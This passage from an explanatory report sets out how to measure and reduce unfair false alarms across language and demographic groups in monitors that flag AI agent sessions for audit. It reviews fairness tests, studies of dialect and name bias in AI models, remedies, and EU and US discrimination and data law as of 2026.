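The company needs both rates, because a monitor that can't read a language may raise few false alarms in it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages and found that, when only false alarms are counted, the language a system reads worst can look the most fairly treated. A monitor that flagged nothing in Hindi typed in Latin letters would have a perfect false alarm rate but would miss the theft of a Hindi speaker's account. More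 capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi typed in Latin letters. The tests covered hate speech, not agent sessions, and two of the three authors work for a company that sells safety software.

Auditors' mistakes can hide a gap in false flags between groups. If auditors wrongly record misconduct more often in group B, some of that group's false flags will count as true ones. A second auditor who reads group B's language well should recheck a sample without seeing the first auditor's findings.

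### Precision by group

Another test compares how often flags are right for each group. The economist Gary Becker proposed this "outcome test" for lending. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more reliably than its white ones, the bank has probably held them to a higher standard. In audits, a lower rate is the warning sign. If 17% of group A's flags are right but only 6% of group B's are, the company seems to be flagging group B on weaker evidence. The test needs only the findings from flagged sessions, which the company already has.

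But precision can differ between groups even under a single standard. Suppose the company flags every session with at least a 10% chance of misconduct. Sessions that look like account theft have an 80% chance, and those with odd payments have a 10% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apparent thefts flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Odd payments flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Real cases among them | 32 + 6 = 38 | 8 + 9 = 17 |
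| Precision | 38% | 17% |

The company treated every apparent theft alike and every odd payment alike. Precision is lower in group B only because fewer of its flags were for the more serious kind. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes this problem in police searches. A double standard would show up in borderline cases, but the success rate averages over every case above the threshold.

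Infra-marginality can also hide discrimination. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers, so the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues built a model that estimates both the officers' search thresholds and the spread of risk among drivers. It suggested that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of contraband was at least 6%, and white drivers when it was at least 9%. These estimates depend on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions, but they fit the higher search rate for Black drivers better than the outcome test does.

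*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) combines the two comparisons. It proves that a group faces a lower threshold if it is searched more often and a smaller share of those searches succeed, provided that risk is, roughly, equally hard to judge in both groups. Group B meets the criteria for unfair treatment under this stricter test, since 0.49% of its sessions are flagged, against 0.18% for group A, and its flags have lower precision. In Raleigh the two comparisons give conflicting results, so the combined test is inconclusive. For agents, the proviso is the test's weak point, because risk is harder to judge in a group whose language the monitor reads badly.

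Unlike researchers who study the police, the company knows every session's score and threshold, so it can audit sessions that score just above the threshold and compare the share of real cases in each group. If 30 of 300 such sessions are real cases in group A but only 12 of 300 in group B, the same score is weaker evidence of a real case in group B, and infra-marginality can't explain the difference. Collecting 300 borderline sessions from a small group may take weeks.

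### Paired sessions

None of these comparisons identifies the feature responsible. To test whether a name or writing style affects the monitor's score, the company can copy a session, change only that feature, keep every action the same, and have the monitor score both versions. The company doesn't need to know any real user's traits to do this.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used this method in *Not Safe for All* to test filters that screen requests to image generators. They had an AI model rewrite 4,616 prompts in five English dialects. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 43.8% in Chicano English and about 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service detected slightly fewer harmful prompts in Jamaican and African American English. A company therefore can't assume that test results for one dialect hold for others.

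To check whether the filters were reacting to any unusual text, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until their numerical similarity to the originals matched that of the dialect versions. Dialect still raised flag rates by up to 28 percentage points more than typos did.

*MortarBench* (2026), which tested AI models on mortgage applications, comes closer to the invoice agent's work. It added a deposit to a bank statement, changed only the payer's name, and asked the models which deposits might come from abroad. On average, the models picked non-English company names about 65 percentage points more often than English ones. A monitor with the same bias would treat a local supplier with an Arabic name as a foreign recipient.

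The test has to use cues that a monitor encounters in real use. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews evidence that safety training may suppress a model's reaction to an explicitly stated identity but not its reaction to dialect. A test that adds "the user is Black" to a session could therefore miss bias that dialect would trigger in real use.

Random variation is a bigger difficulty, because an AI model can give different verdicts on the same session. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) therefore compares several responses for each name. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 3,000 real call-centre transcripts. When the researchers changed details such as the employee's name, religion or past ratings, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the verdicts changed, depending on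 the model. If a model's verdicts also changed on 5% of unaltered transcripts, a rate of 5.4% would be almost entirely random variation.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report making a related mistake. They gave AI models the same job, loan and medical cases under six names each, then compared the spread of the six scores with the difference between two repeat runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they first took for substantial disparity. But six random scores spread about 2.25 times as far apart as two, so most of that ratio would appear even if the names had no effect. After they corrected for this, the only consistent effects were small ones in hiring, where names suggesting white men scored lowest. They also note that names associated with race signal social class, so a paired test measures the reaction to both.

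A company should also count how many verdicts change in each direction. Suppose it runs 2,000 pairs and the verdict differs in 80. If 60 of those sessions get a flag only under group B's name and 20 only under group A's, the difference is very unlikely to have arisen by chance. If the split is 40 and 40, the monitor is unreliable but not biased between these names. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, though, 2,000 ordinary harmless sessions would produce only two flags, so the company should build its pairs from sessions that score near the threshold or compare the scores themselves.

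This test can't find a proxy in the actions, because both versions contain the same actions. The night-time rule would pass every name and dialect test, even though it makes group B's false alarm rate more than three times group A's.

### Removing a feature

To find out whether a suspect feature is worth keeping, the company can remove it, retrain the monitor, and measure how detection and the gap between groups change. If the monitor is an AI model that reads whole sessions, the company can instead delete the timestamps or names from the text.

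Without the night-time signal, both groups in the example would have a false alarm rate of 0.1%. False flags would fall from 177 to 100 a day overall, and from 46 to 10 in group B. If detection also fell from 60% to 58%, one more real case would be missed each day. Avoiding 77 audits at 60 dollars each would save 4,620 dollars a day, but the missed case would cost 30,000 dollars. On these figures, the signal seems worth keeping.

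That comparison puts the smaller monitor at a disadvantage, because it now uses fewer audits. The company should lower the monitor's threshold until it raises as many flags as before, then measure detection again. If the new flags recover the lost case, the other signals can replace the night-time signal. If they don't, the company knows how much detection it would lose by sparing group B the extra false flags.

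The two versions need to score the same planted cases, because random variation between separate sets would hide a difference of two points. The company should also remove related features together. If the time of day and the user's time zone carry the same information, removing either one will change little, because the retrained monitor can rely on the other. Each would then look harmless and useless, although together they might account for the whole gap.

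### Why the measures conflict

Even a monitor without proxies usually can't satisfy every measure of fairness. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) consider three reasonable conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that a score of 10% means a 10% chance of harm in both. Harmless cases should have the same average score in both groups, and so should harmful ones. They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

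Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar conflict for flags from the definitions of the rates. With *b* for a group's base rate and *d* for its detection rate, its false alarm rate is

*b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) / precision × *d*.

Suppose the trigger has a precision of 25% and a detection rate of 60% in both groups, but misconduct is twice as common in one of them. These are the results for 100,000 sessions from each group.

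| | Lower base rate | Higher base rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| True flags | 30 | 60 |
| False flags | 90 | 180 |
| False alarm rate | about 0.09% | about 0.18% |

The second group has twice as many true flags, so it must also have twice as many false ones for a quarter of its flags to be real. The two groups have almost the same number of harmless sessions, so the second group's false alarm rate is about twice as high. The company could hold both false alarm rates at 0.09%, but then precision in the second group would rise to 40%.

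This conflict lay behind a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.

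### Which measure suits an audit flag

For an audit flag, the best main measure is the false alarm rate in each group. This rate is a harmless user's chance of being flagged, and a flag may leave them waiting for a payment while a stranger reads their files. Chouldechova shows that unequal error rates lead to unequal harm when a high-risk rating brings a penalty. If a flag brought help, as a warning about a stolen account does, a low detection rate would be the greater concern.

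Defenders of a single threshold would object that two sessions with the same probability of misconduct should get the same treatment. If base rates differ, equal false alarm rates can require the company to audit a session from one group but ignore an equally suspicious one from the other. Simoiu and colleagues define discrimination as this kind of difference in thresholds. The reply is that, with one threshold, harmless users in a group with more misconduct face more audits because of what other people did. This disagreement can't be resolved mathematically. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend neither position, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

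For agent sessions, the dispute matters less than it seems, because a company has no good way to learn each group's base rate. Distinguishing a base rate of 0.05% from one of 0.10% would take about 24,000 random audits in each group. At 62 audits a day, covering both groups would take more than two years. Until it has such evidence, the company should assume the base rates are equal. Under that assumption, the measures don't conflict, and a gap in false alarm rates is a reason to look for a fault in the monitor.

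Equal flag rates can hide a proxy, so the company should publish each group's false alarm and detection rates together, comparing users who do similar work. It should also compare precision near the threshold to check that a score means the same in every group.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to use a feature only if it describes conduct and someone can explain in writing how that conduct leads to harm. "The agent sent the customer list outside the company" easily passes this test, but "the agent worked at 2 a.m." doesn't. The drawback is losing weak signals that work for reasons nobody understands, which make up most of what anomaly detectors find. Those detectors can still send sessions to an AI monitor, as long as their flags don't go directly to people.

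Sabadin and colleagues predict that monitors that look for conduct, such as a request for secrecy or a demand for payment, will treat languages more equally than those that look for suspicious words. They haven't tested this, because suitable test cases don't yet exist. Conduct features can also correlate with a trait. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) considers a bank that flags one group more often, partly because of transaction patterns it regards as legitimate signs of risk. The written link between a feature and harm therefore needs evidence.

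Comparing an agent with others on the same task removes differences due only to the kind of work. But the baselines are noisier, as in anomaly detection, and the task may itself be a proxy. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which banks refused loans in minority neighbourhoods. A study that compared only borrowers from the same neighbourhood would find no discrimination. Similarly, a company that compares remittance agents, which send money to users' relatives abroad, only with one another won't notice that it audits all of them too often.

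If the monitor predicts the wrong thing, changing its inputs may not help. In the US tax study, the racial gap reversed when the target changed from wrongly claimed credits to total unpaid tax. A company could train its monitor to predict the loss a session causes instead of whether it breaches the terms of use. Losses are harder to estimate than breaches, though, and serious losses are rare, so the monitor would have fewer examples to learn from.

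If a monitor handles a dialect poorly, more varied training data can help. Kim and colleagues removed the gap in one filter by retraining it on equal shares of standard English and the five dialects. Most of the benefit came from including more dialect examples, not from the more elaborate training method they also tried. The company would need labelled sessions in every dialect, and machine-written sessions may not resemble how its users write.

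Hiding identity cues from reviewers is easy, but it is an incomplete fix. Software can replace names with "supplier 1" and "supplier 2" and translate everything into one language. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in which an AI model fills in a short form and a fixed rule decides from the form. The rule never receives the name, but the model still does. *MortarBench* found that rewriting Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in Latin letters reduced the models' bias only to about the level for Spanish and French names. Telling models to be fair helps less, and Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that it brought only modest improvements.

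Names can be evidence, since a thief may use a supplier name that differs from the real one by a single letter. Auditors also need names to know whom to call. The company can still get most of the benefit of hiding names if it reveals them only after the auditor has recorded an initial judgement.

Requiring a written reason for every flag gives reviewers something to check, though reasons take time to write and read. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) makes an AI model cite evidence for and against escalating each money-laundering alert and list what is missing. The system then changes the facts slightly to test whether the recommendation and the reasons change with them. It scored 0.98 for valid citations but only 0.76 on this test, so a properly cited reason isn't always the real one. The stock phrases on New York police forms suggest that the reasons people write down aren't always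 the real ones either.

Mild consequences for flagged users reduce the harm from any remaining bias. Until an audit ends, the company can hold a single irreversible payment instead of suspending the account, and keep the flag off the user's record so it doesn't raise later scores. However, a real thief can keep using the account for everything else during the audit.

Appeals catch some of the mistakes that audits make. A different auditor should hear each appeal, and the company should accept it in the user's own language. Users have to know about a flag to appeal it, but in a few cases telling the user would help someone destroy evidence, so the company may have to delay the notice until the audit is over. Appeals also take reviewers' time. The number of appeals is a poor measure of fairness, because the people least able to complain in the company's language are often the ones whose writing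 its monitor interprets least accurately.

### One threshold or one for each group

A company could also keep the monitor as it is and raise the threshold for group B until both groups have the same false alarm rate. In the night-time example, this would spare group B about 31 false flags a day. But a higher threshold misses more real cases. If detection in group B fell from 60% to 45%, the trigger would miss about five more of that group's cases every week. Some of the victims would be members of group B with stolen accounts.

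A single threshold can hold one group to a stricter standard than another. If a score of 6 means a 2% chance of misconduct in group A and 0.5% in group B, a shared threshold of 6 flags people in group B at a lower risk, and a separate threshold would correct that. But the company would have to know each user's group and treat people differently because of it, which creates a legal problem even if the aim is equality. US federal law, for instance, forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race, religion, sex or national origin in tests for hiring and promotion.

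Fixing the score is better than moving the threshold. Removing the night-time signal closes the gap without using anyone's traits, and it may reduce detection only slightly. A compromise is to calibrate the monitor separately for each language, since its errors depend on the language. Language is itself a proxy, so the company should first check that the new thresholds make scores equally accurate across languages and don't leave any language with much worse detection.

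### When nobody has recorded the trait

Most operators don't know their users' ethnicity, religion or disabilities. They can start by comparing false alarm rates across data that sessions already contain, such as language, time of day and payment method. This finds likely proxies, but it can't measure how much of the burden of false alarms falls on any group of people.

The company could guess traits from names and addresses, as the tax researchers did, but wrong guesses can make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose group B makes up 10% of users and the guess is right 80% of the time in both groups. Because group A is much larger, only 31% of the users labelled B belong to group B. The company would measure false alarm rates of 0.24% for the users labelled B and 0.15% for the others, a ratio of 1.6, when the real ratio is more than 3.

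Errors can also exaggerate a gap. If the software recognises members of group B only when they have distinctive names, and the monitor also reacts to those names, the measured flag rate will be higher than the rate for the whole group. The company can check its guesses against a sample of users who have stated their own traits.

With a volunteer panel, the company doesn't have to guess which group each user belongs to. If the panel has 100 members from each group and each member runs 200 sessions a year, the company would expect about 29 false flags in group A and 92 in group B. That difference is weaker evidence if a few members with unusual habits account for most of the flags. Volunteers also differ from other users, since people who distrust the company may stay away and people who have already had trouble with it may be keen to join.

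Synthetic pairs are the easiest place to start because they need no one's personal data. They can show whether a flag responds to a name or a dialect, but not whether it responds to a habit that real members of a group share. To test for such habits, the company eventually needs trait data from real people, which is legally more complicated.

### The law in late 2026

In the EU and the UK, indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Nobody has to prove intent. EU law covers ethnic origin and sex in services offered to the public, but religion, disability and age mainly at work, and the UK's Equality Act goes further. These rules could apply to a company that sells agents to consumers if its flags delay or suspend the accounts of one ethnic group more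 often. Catching account thieves is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about whether a less burdensome signal could catch them. A feature removal test provides useful evidence on that question.

The US equivalent, disparate impact, is now much weaker at the federal level. An executive order rejected the doctrine in April 2025, and in September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its investigators to close all pending charges based on it, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2025). In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department called the commission's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional, though Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* notes that the opinion isn't binding.

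Neither step repeals Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability* explains that Congress wrote disparate impact into the law in 1991. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) predicts that private lawsuits over hiring software will partly make up for reduced federal enforcement. Title VII could apply to a flag if an employer monitors its staff's agents and uses the results in decisions about discipline or promotion.

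Title VI, which applies to organisations that receive federal money, has changed more. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025, and Ogletree Deakins lists similar rules issued by the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor departments by July 2026. A city that used federal funds for a benefits agent would now mainly face claims of intentional discrimination under those rules. Unequal results can still be evidence of intent, and some state and local laws still prohibit them, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?*.

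In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits how a company may test its flags. Article 9 prohibits the use of data revealing ethnic origin, religion, health and certain other traits unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, which members of a volunteer panel can give. Guessing ethnicity from surnames is probably prohibited too, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 covers sensitive facts that someone can infer from other data. Article 9 doesn't cover sex, age or nationality, so comparing flags by those traits is easier.

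Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It usually won't cover a flag that only sends a session to an auditor, but it could cover one that automatically suspends an account someone depends on for their living. It could also cover a score that auditors always follow, since the court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Both articles may change, because a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

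The EU's AI Act now offers another route to trait data. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, added Article 4a, which allows the exceptional use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the article applies to providers of high-risk AI systems when this is strictly necessary, and extends to providers and deployers of other AI systems. An agent monitor could therefore qualify even if it isn't high-risk. According to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, that extension covers only biases likely to harm health and safety, fundamental rights, or people whom EU discrimination law protects. False flags concentrated on one ethnic group would plausibly qualify.

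Article 4a permits this testing but doesn't require it. The company has to secure the data, limit its re-use, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. DLA Piper's list of safeguards also includes showing that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't achieve the same purpose. So a company should run synthetic pairs first, for legal as well as practical reasons. If its monitor passes that test but relies on users' habits, such as working at night, the company has a good argument that only data from real users can measure the remaining gap.
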